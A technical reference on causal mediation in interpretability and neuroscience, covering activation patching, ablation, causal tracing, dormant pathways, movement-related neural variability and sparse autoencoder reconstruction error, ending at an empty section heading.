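*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the quantities that causal mediation analysis measures. One of its examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease, so the drug can act on the disease directly or through the aspirin.

Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. $P(x)$ is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when treated, and $Y(x,p)$ is the patient's health under treatment $x$ with an amount $p$ of aspirin. Averaged over patients, the effects are

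$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x,P(x)) - Y(x^*,P(x^*))\big]\\
\text{direct} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x,P(x^*)) - Y(x^*,P(x^*))\big]\\
\text{indirect} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x^*,P(x)) - Y(x^*,P(x^*))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

To find the direct effect, a doctor would give patients the drug but keep each one's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, the doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

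If the drug adds 2 points of health and the extra aspirin adds 3, whatever else the patient takes, then the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is 3 and the total is 5. But the two effects do not always add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug helps this patient only when taken with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works. The whole benefit comes from the combination, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

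These effects are hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Pearl shows that the effects can be estimated from separate groups of patients under extra assumptions, for example that nothing unmeasured influences both aspirin use and recovery.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, which is partly why clean mediation experiments are rare in brains. An experimenter cannot replay a trial with a different image and the brain in the same state, and changes in arousal between trials may influence both the recorded neurons and the choice. The experimenter would also have to make many neurons fire in the exact pattern the other image would have produced, which is rarely possible. In a language model, an experimenter can change only the input and copy the resulting activations exactly.

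### Activation patching

Researchers call the language-model version of this experiment *activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its internal activity.
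2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" and favours "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with its saved value from the clean run. The model then calculates everything after that point as usual.

The researcher compares the outputs, often by subtracting the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The total effect of changing the landmark is then 8, and the component's indirect effect is 6. In Pearl's notation, $x$ is the Colosseum prompt, $x^*$ is the Louvre prompt and $P$ is the component.

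Copying a clean value into a corrupted run is called *denoising*, and it tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. *Noising* goes the other way: the researcher copies a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not mirror images. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the difference between them. Denoising measures Pearl's indirect effect, and noising measures that effect plus an interaction,

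$$Y(x,P(x)) - Y(x,P(x^*)) - Y(x^*,P(x)) + Y(x^*,P(x^*)).$$

For the patient who needs both the drug and aspirin, denoising gives 0 and noising gives the full benefit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention that calls the noising result the "natural indirect effect", but Pearl uses that term for the denoising result.

A patch also changes what every later layer receives, so its effect can differ greatly from the component's direct contribution to the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during its training. The score is a weighted sum of the final state, so each component's direct contribution is easy to calculate. Across about 695 pairs of answers, ranking components by direct contribution did not predict their ranking by patching. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03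 in the other.

### Three small circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show how the direction of patching affects what a researcher finds. The output of one is on if A or B is on, while the output of the other is on only if both are. A third circuit, "power and A", adds a supporting component, the power, and its output is on only if the power and A are both on.

In the clean run, every part is on and so is the output. In the corrupted run, A and B are off, but the power stays on.

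| Circuit | Part tested | Clean value into corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupted value into clean run (noising) | Zero ablation in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | restores the output | no change | no change |
| A and B | A | no change | stops the output | stops the output |
| Power and A | A | restores the output | stops the output | stops the output |
| Power and A | Power | no change | no change | stops the output |

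In "A or B", restoring A is enough to turn the output on, but removing A has no effect because B is still on. In "A and B", removing A turns the output off, but restoring A has no effect while B is off. A researcher who used only ablation would miss A in the "or" circuit, and one who used only denoising would miss it in the "and" circuit.

Patching the power never has an effect, because it replaces "on" with "on", whereas zero ablation makes the power look essential. This difference is the main advantage of patching for telling computation from support. But denoising and zero ablation alone cannot separate the power from A in "A and B", since restoring either one does not restore the output and removing either one stops it. Noising separates them because it turns A off but leaves the power on.

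GPT-2 Small contains parts that behave like A in each of the first two circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched its attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name-completion task. The clean prompts repeated one name, while the corrupted ones used three different names. For one name mover, a head that copies the answer to the output, denoising raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.6, but noising lowered it by only 0.3. By contrast, denoising any one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name had almost no effect, but all nine ranked among the 26 most important heads by the effect of noising.

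A head that matters more under denoising may have a backup, as A does in "A or B", but it doesn't have to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this for four heads that resemble the name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name movers were working, so those three and the main name movers were not backing each other up.

The effects of single heads are not additive either. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is disabled.

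Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction vanishes if later layers add the component's effect to the effect of everything else. It also stays small if the two prompts produce similar activity and the later layers respond smoothly. In a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On name completion with three different names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

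### What the contrast pair leaves out

Patching finds no effect of the power only because the power is on in both runs. If the corrupted prompt also turned the power off, "power and A" would behave like "A and B", and noising would show an effect of the power as readily as one of A. What counts as computation therefore depends on the two prompts, known as a *contrast pair*. A researcher who compares a normal sentence with a string of random words may pick up any support that the model adjusts for unusual text, just as an experimenter who compares hard problems with easy ones will pick up breathing.

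Narrow contrasts reduce this risk. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several for the Colosseum prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out activity that depends on the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian picks out activity that depends on the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" picks out activity that determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

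But a narrow contrast can also hide computation. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss components that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one, so these components will show no effect, just as a power supply would. A researcher therefore needs more than one pair of prompts with no effect to classify a component as support, and has to vary the other things the answer depends on as well.

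In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used two contrasts to find out what different components carry. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and patched activity between questions with different numbers. At the last token, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. They then patched between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the MLPs fell sharply, while the attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same. The attention blocks therefore seem to bring the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs produce the result. A researcher who used only the same-result pairs could easily have dismissed the MLPs.

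The choice of sentences matters even when researchers study the same model and nominally the same behaviour. Vig and colleagues (2020), who introduced mediation analysis to the study of gender bias in language models, found the relevant heads of GPT-2 in the middle layers. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, found them mostly in the last layers of GPT-2 Small. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the sentences did. Vig and colleagues had mainly tested how the model decides whom a pronoun refers to, whereas Chintam and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "she", and patched in activity from "The man said that". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that each choice in setting up the corrupted run can lead to a different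 circuit for the same model and task.

### Swapping a value and removing it

Since zero ablation flags the power and patching does not, a researcher could compare the two on every component. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, developed a measure that does this. For each component, they either swap in its output from a similar prompt or set its output to zero. They then calculate

$$\delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

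where $Y$ is the normal margin between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. A positive $\delta$ means that wrong content does more harm than no content, and Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the component carries content. If $\delta$ is negative, they call the component a "substrate", which is close to what this reference calls support.

GPT-2 Small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output at the last token with its output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from the top prediction to 95th. Across 500 pairs of factual prompts, swapping this MLP's output had 2.3 times the effect of setting it to zero. The MLP ranked between 9th and 13th of 24 components on three standard measures of importance, but first when components were ranked by the effect of the swap.

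Guo and colleagues varied the prompt that supplied the replacement to find out what the first MLP carries. The swap's effect was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation (such as "is a citizen of") differed. It fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same, so the MLP mainly carries the relation. Attention in the tenth layer mainly carries the subject, since its effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same. Holding the late layers at their normal outputs while swapping the first MLP removed 82% of the swap's effect, so most of the MLP's influence passes through the late layers.

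The sign of $\delta$ can still mislabel a component that carries information on top of a large constant. The part in the earlier yes-or-no example outputs 6 for yes and 4 for no. Swapping in its output from a random question changes the value by 0 or 2, for a mean squared change of 2. Setting it to zero changes the value by 6 or 4, for a mean squared change of 26. By this measure, the part would count as a substrate, although it determines the answer. Guo and colleagues say that the label depends on the task and the interventions, and they checked their results with mean ablation.

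Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that patching and ablation measure different quantities even in a very simple model. In this model, each part adds a signal to a running total, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the strength of part $i$'s signal on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ the weight it has in the total. Patching the part from input $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ and ablating it in the run on $x_B$ change the total by

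$$\beta_i\,\big[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The patching effect depends on how much a part's level differs between two inputs, while the ablation effect depends on its level on one of them. A constant power supply has the same level on both inputs, but that level may be high. Neither quantity limits the other, so a part can be sufficient under patching without being necessary under ablation.

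For example, suppose two parts each have a signal of 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, both have weights of 1, and only they contribute to the total. The total on $x_B$ is −1. Patching either part raises it to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either part raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. An experimenter might suspect that another part had compensated for the ablated one, but this model has no mechanism for that.

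The theorem assumes that contributions add and that removing one leaves the others unchanged. These assumptions don't generally hold for a transformer, so Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values in a list. A marker indicated whether the network should use the displayed key as shown or decode it first. In one network, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases. When Khemais ablated that MLP by removing the relevant directions from its weights, the network still answered 57% of the questions of the affected type correctly.

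### A case where both tests agree

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that passed both tests in Llama3-70B, Meta's 2024 model. The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and had to complete a third. In the pattern ABA, the first item repeats at the end, and in ABB the second item does. Yang and colleagues built the examples from random tokens so that the model could not rely on familiar phrases, and it was right 95% of the time.

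They proposed that three groups of heads perform the task. Heads in early layers turn each token into an abstract role, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that fills that role.

To test the first two groups of heads, Yang and colleagues paired prompts that had different patterns but the same answer. For example, one prompt might follow ABA and end with "sun map", while the other follows ABB and ends with "map sun", so that the answer to both is "sun". If a head carries the token itself, patching it from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as "sun". If it carries the role B, the patched model should repeat the second item of the first prompt and answer "map", which is not the answer to either prompt. For the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that only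 the token filling the role changed.

Patching picked out a fairly small number of heads in each group, at the expected layers and positions. Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads in order of their patching scores, using 20 new prompts, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. As a control, they repeated the test but replaced each head on the list with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. This time they had to ablate almost all the heads before performance fell as far. So the number of heads removed from those layers does not by itself explain the damage.

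Ablating the heads cumulatively probably helped the two tests to agree. If either of two heads can produce the output, removing one does nothing, but removing both stops the output. A list that includes the backups will therefore pass an ablation test that each head might fail alone. However, the heads' roles are not perfectly abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the early and middle heads across prompts, they still found traces of the particular tokens.

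### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of denoising, *causal tracing*, to find where language models store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activity at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

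$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the restored activity fully recovers the answer. The result can depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer without any patch.

On average, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers. Meng and colleagues used this finding to choose where to apply ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

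Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, checking for each fact whether edits worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest at layers outside the range where researchers usually edit.

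ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to match tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. In that task, the tracing effect predicted success somewhat, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

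This does not show that tracing finds the wrong place, because restoring activity shows which states are enough to bring back an answer, while editing shows which weights can override it. Someone can change what a radio plays by connecting its loudspeaker to another radio, but that is no evidence that the loudspeaker selects the station. Similarly, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

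### Dormant pathways

A patch can also change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 for patches that change one direction of a model's state rather than a whole component.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, but later layers do not use it, so it is an idle copy like neuron K in the last section. The second is always 0, but the model would answer "Rome" if anything raised it to 1. Patching either coordinate alone does nothing, because the first has no effect on the output and the second has the same value in both runs.

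Now let the researcher patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Louvre state becomes

$$(-1,0) + v\,\big[v \cdot \big((1,0) - (-1,0)\big)\big] = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model answers "Rome". The information came from the idle copy and the effect from the dormant coordinate, although neither normally affects the answer. Distributed alignment search selects directions by how well they shift the output, so it can select combinations like this one.

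Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches. The objection is a good reason not to reject every direction that has an idle component, but it does not remove the problem in the example, where the model never uses the second coordinate unless it is patched. A researcher can look for this problem by recording the coordinate on many ordinary inputs and checking whether it ever reaches the patched value.

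Dormant pathways are one case of a more general problem, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call *divergence* in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, even if every copied number comes from a real run. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two inputs give the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, and each moved states further from the natural ones than chance variation would explain.

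Divergence is harmless if it doesn't change the result of the network's next step. If that step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and all later steps are unchanged. Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. The intervention may also cause changes that the chosen test does not reveal. A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that output.

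As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the procedure that selects which directions to swap. The penalty grows as the altered states move away from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version that applied the penalty only to the swapped directions also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and a state close to natural ones could still activate a pathway that the model rarely uses.

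Nadaf's software for reward models includes a simpler check, which flags patches that move activity unusually far from its normal range. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if the score barely changes and as pernicious if the score changes a lot. The check is useful as a warning, but the size of the effect is not enough to tell whether a patch is harmless, because a patch may change the score a lot while still working through the model's usual pathway, or may change something that the score does not measure.

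## Is activity that the task does not explain just noise?

An experimenter who shows a mouse the same picture 100 times gets 100 different responses from the same neuron, and usually averages them. If the neuron fires 10 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the trials are independent, the mean of 100 trials is accurate to about $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$ spikes. Averaging shows the typical response to the picture clearly, but it hides anything that happens at different moments on different trials, whether or not it is random. For example, if the neuron also fires whenever the mouse stretches a hind leg, the average won't show this.

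### Movements the task does not require

In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the variability such movements explain. Eleven mice with their heads held still started each trial by grabbing a handle. Lights or clicks then came from the left or right, and after a one-second delay the mouse licked a spout on the same side for water. The task required grabbing and licking, but the mice also whisked, moved their noses and flexed their hind legs. Two cameras and several sensors tracked these movements. Another camera filmed the upper surface of the cortex, where a fluorescent protein glowed brighter when neurons were active.

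Musall and colleagues used ridge regression to predict brain activity at each moment from task events and movements, and tested the predictions on held-out data. The full model explained 41% of the variance in the cortex-wide images. They then measured how much variance each group of variables explained alone, and how much less the full model explained when they scrambled only that group in time. They repeated the analysis on more than 13,000 single neurons in ten mice.

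| Variables | Whole cortex, alone | Whole cortex, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task events | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Required movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |

The 2.9% is not the share of cortical activity devoted to the task. Mice fidget at fairly regular points in a trial, so the unrequired movements can reproduce about 83% of what the task events explain, and regression cannot determine which of the two is responsible for that overlap. Variance also doesn't measure importance, because a small signal can determine a choice.

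Averaging can also make activity related to movement look like a decision building up. In a frontal area that mice need for this kind of licking decision, mean activity climbed smoothly through the second half of the trial. Musall and colleagues split the prediction into its parts and found that this climb was the sum of three components. The task component rose during the stimulus and then levelled off, the component for unrequired movements rose during the delay, and the component for required movements rose from about 350 milliseconds before the response.

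A study published the same year recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex and separated their shared activity from the random activity of individual cells. The mice ran freely on a ball, often in darkness. The experimenters divided the neurons into two sets and looked for patterns of activity that matched across the sets. In the 128 strongest patterns, about two thirds of the variance was shared, and movements of the face predicted 31% of that shared variance. Most of the remaining shared variance is still unexplained, but it can't be independent noise in each cell, because the two sets of cells varied together.

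### What the movement signals might do

A neuron may fire with a movement because it commands the movement, receives a copy of the command, or responds to the resulting sensation. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) used timing to distinguish these possibilities in more than 50,000 neurons from mice that licked left or right according to the pitch of a tone. On average, activity in the touch areas of the cortex best matched movements made about 13 milliseconds earlier, while activity in a frontal motor area best matched movements made about 9 milliseconds later. Movement signals appeared almost everywhere, as in the brain-wide map of Angelaki and colleagues, but were strongest in the medulla, the part of the brainstem that controls the face and tongue.

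The mice's movements before they licked also predicted their choices. A decoder using video from the tone and the delay scored 0.66, on the same scale as choice probability, where 0.5 is chance. A neuron that seems to encode the choice might therefore encode a movement, such as a twitch of the jaw. To check, Wang and colleagues picked out correct trials on which the mouse's movements suggested one side but it then licked the other. On these trials, some neurons followed the movement and others followed the choice. The frontal motor area had 4.8 choice neurons for every movement neuron, and the medulla had 1.2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cameras may have missed some movements, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that choice signals only reflect movement. *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions with ongoing movement* (2026) likewise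 reports that posture and movement cannot fully account for signals about earlier trials in the anterior cingulate, another frontal area.

Researchers disagree about what the movement signals are for. Musall and colleagues think that how widely the signals spread suggests a critical role in cortical processing, perhaps in predicting what the animal will sense as it moves. Wang and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest that brain areas are so densely connected that filtering out every irrelevant signal might require very complex gating, so some signals may reach areas that don't use them. Caution seems right, because neither group altered the movement signals to see what would change.

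In monkeys, much of the effect comes from eye movements, which shift the image that reaches the eye. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, recorded from the visual cortex of two macaques that fidgeted during visual tasks. When the animals could look around freely, movements uniquely explained more than 0.1% of the variance in 67% of the recorded units. When they held their gaze on a dot, so that the experimenters knew what image reached the eye, this was true of only 5%. Most of the apparent movement signal was therefore an ordinary visual response to image changes that the experimenters had not tracked.

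Gant and Młynarski (2026), in *Locomotion optimizes sensory representations through a computational principle shared by rodents and primates*, offer a reason for the difference between species. They filmed natural scenes with a camera near the ground, either moving or held in place, and passed the videos through filters that resemble cells in a mouse's primary visual cortex. The outputs varied much more when the camera moved. They calculated which response curve would let a model neuron transmit the most information for a given number of spikes. During movement, the best curve had a gentler slope and a higher maximum rate, which matches the stronger visual responses of running mice. Adjusting the curve helped little for filters that detect very fine detail, like those at the centre of a monkey's vision.

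According to this theory, the running signal is housekeeping, because it keeps vision accurate without determining what the animal sees. But the theory is about locomotion, and Musall's mice could not run, so their leg and whisker signals may need another explanation.

### When shared variation harms a code

Neuroscientists use the term *noise correlation* for the tendency of two neurons to vary together while the stimulus stays the same. The direction of this shared variation determines whether it limits what anyone can decode.

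Take two neurons that both prefer the right, each firing 10 spikes on average for a light on the left and 12 for one on the right. On every trial a private fluctuation with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$ changes each count, and a shared fluctuation with variance $s^2 = 4$ adds the same amount to both. When both counts are high, a decoder can't tell whether the light was on the right or the shared fluctuation was large. Now let the second neuron prefer the left, with 12 spikes for left and 10 for right. The decoder can subtract one count from the other, and the shared fluctuation cancels. Writing $d'$ for the distance between the two sets of responses, measured in standard deviations along the best direction for telling them apart,

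$$d'^2_{\text{same}} = \frac{8}{\sigma^2 + 2s^2} = 0.89, \qquad d'^2_{\text{opposite}} = \frac{8}{\sigma^2} = 8.$$

If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the best decoder is correct 68% of the time with the first pair and 92% with the second. If all the neurons prefer the right, adding more never raises accuracy above 69%, because their private fluctuations average out but the shared one does not. With equal numbers preferring each side, accuracy approaches 100% as more neurons are added.

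Mouse visual cortex is closer to the harmless case. In the recordings of 10,000 neurons, the directions that followed the animal's behaviour contained only 11% of the variance due to the pictures, and nearly all of that lay along a single direction, in which most neurons rose or fell together. A decoder identifying which of 32 pictures was shown made errors 10% of the time when it used directions reserved for the stimulus, and 57% of the time when it used directions reserved for behaviour, which was no better than with random directions. *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex* (Mayer and Młynarski, 2026) shows by simulation that running can change how strongly a neuron responds to particular stimuli, and so add information about behaviour, without making the population's visual code less accurate.

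Variation that leaves one code intact may still matter elsewhere, since another area could read the behaviour directions and ignore the picture.

### The brain at rest

Brain-imaging researchers once treated the brain activity of a person lying idle in a scanner as a baseline to subtract. In 1995 Bharat Biswal and colleagues found that slow fluctuations in the left and right motor cortex are correlated even when the person keeps still. Many researchers have since used such correlations to look for markers of cognition and psychiatric illness. They usually take the fluctuations to reflect communication between particular regions.

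Two recent papers challenge that reading. *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025) argues that fluctuations lasting seconds largely reflect a single arousal process that spans the whole organism. Ryan Raut's team could predict neural activity, oxygen levels and metabolism across the brain from changes in pupil size, according to WashU's *Brain's dynamics can be accurately tracked from a mouse's eyes*. *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences in functional brain networks* (2026) extends the argument to differences between individuals' resting networks.

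Researchers have interpreted the same fluctuations first as noise, then as communication, and now partly as a change in bodily state. Predicting the fluctuations well from the pupil does not rule out communication, because regions may exchange signals whose strength depends on arousal.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

In language models, the unexplained remainder has an exact definition. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more interpretable units with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an internal state $x$, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and calculates

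$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, but the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of its entries to zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the model's state. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as so few features allow. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The *reconstruction error*, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the features miss.

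In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this error "dark matter" and study it in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Larger SAEs left smaller errors, but the trend suggested that the error would never reach zero, and larger and smaller SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens. A linear map from the state predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length even better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variance.

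The error must be somewhat predictable, because the state determines it exactly. But the fact that such a simple map works so well means the SAE is missing whole directions of the state. The part of the error that the map could not predict looks more like noise. In the middle layers it hardly shrank as SAEs grew, and a new SAE trained on it found features that were less interpretable. Yet it increased the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size, just as the predictable part did.

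How much performance disappears with the error depends on how one counts. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) sets out two common measures, both based on cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the correct next token:

$$\Delta CE = CE_{\hat{x}} - CE_x, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\hat{x}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_x}.$$

Here $CE_x$ is the normal model's loss, $CE_{\hat{x}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the state, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the state. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12, using natural logarithms. The SAE recovers 97% of the loss, even though the increase of 0.3 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 26%. The percentage is misleadingly high because zero ablation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

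Researchers also disagreed about whether the error does more harm than its size warrants. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that dropping it hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size. Later work found no such gap when the random change was in the direction of the difference between two real states. This does little to show that the error is harmless, because moving a state in such a direction partly replaces one input's content with another's.

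A small error does not show that the features are right, either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. SAEs that could use fewer features at once than the data really contained reconstructed it better than the correct SAE did, by mixing several true features into one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when states vary along only one direction $v$, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct them perfectly with different features. One can write $av$, for example, as

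$$av = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-), \qquad d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. The two features lean in opposite directions along $u$, which the state does not contain at all, and cancel each other there. Deleting one of them leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. When $\theta$ is above 60°, that is more than the $a^2$ left by deleting both, so an ablation would make each feature look more important than the pair.

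### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses few active features, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of rewriting a state. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

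Replacing an 18-layer model's MLPs with features and ignoring the errors, meaning whatever the features missed, changed the model's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text could be lower.

For a graph of one prompt, they therefore add the errors back at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their original values. With these fixed, the input to feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is a plain sum over earlier nodes,

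$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ the weight of its connection to $t$. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The nodes are features, the prompt's tokens, possible outputs and the errors. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.

Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in. If a feature receives 3 units of input from other features, 1 from a token and 2 from an error node, the graph doesn't show where a third of its input came from, even though the model calculated that third from the prompt. The Alignment Forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* notes that error nodes often account for a substantial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

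With the errors restored, the output matches the original model's exactly. This match is built in, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones, and Ameisen and colleagues say it does not guarantee that the mechanism is the same. They tested the mechanism by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph. The effects mostly agreed qualitatively with the graph, with some deviations.

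What counts as explained also depends on the tool. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares graphs from sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. In one comparison, predicting one graph from another by pairing single features scored 0.22, where 1 would be perfect, and allowing combinations of features raised the score to 0.57.

### What would justify calling it noise

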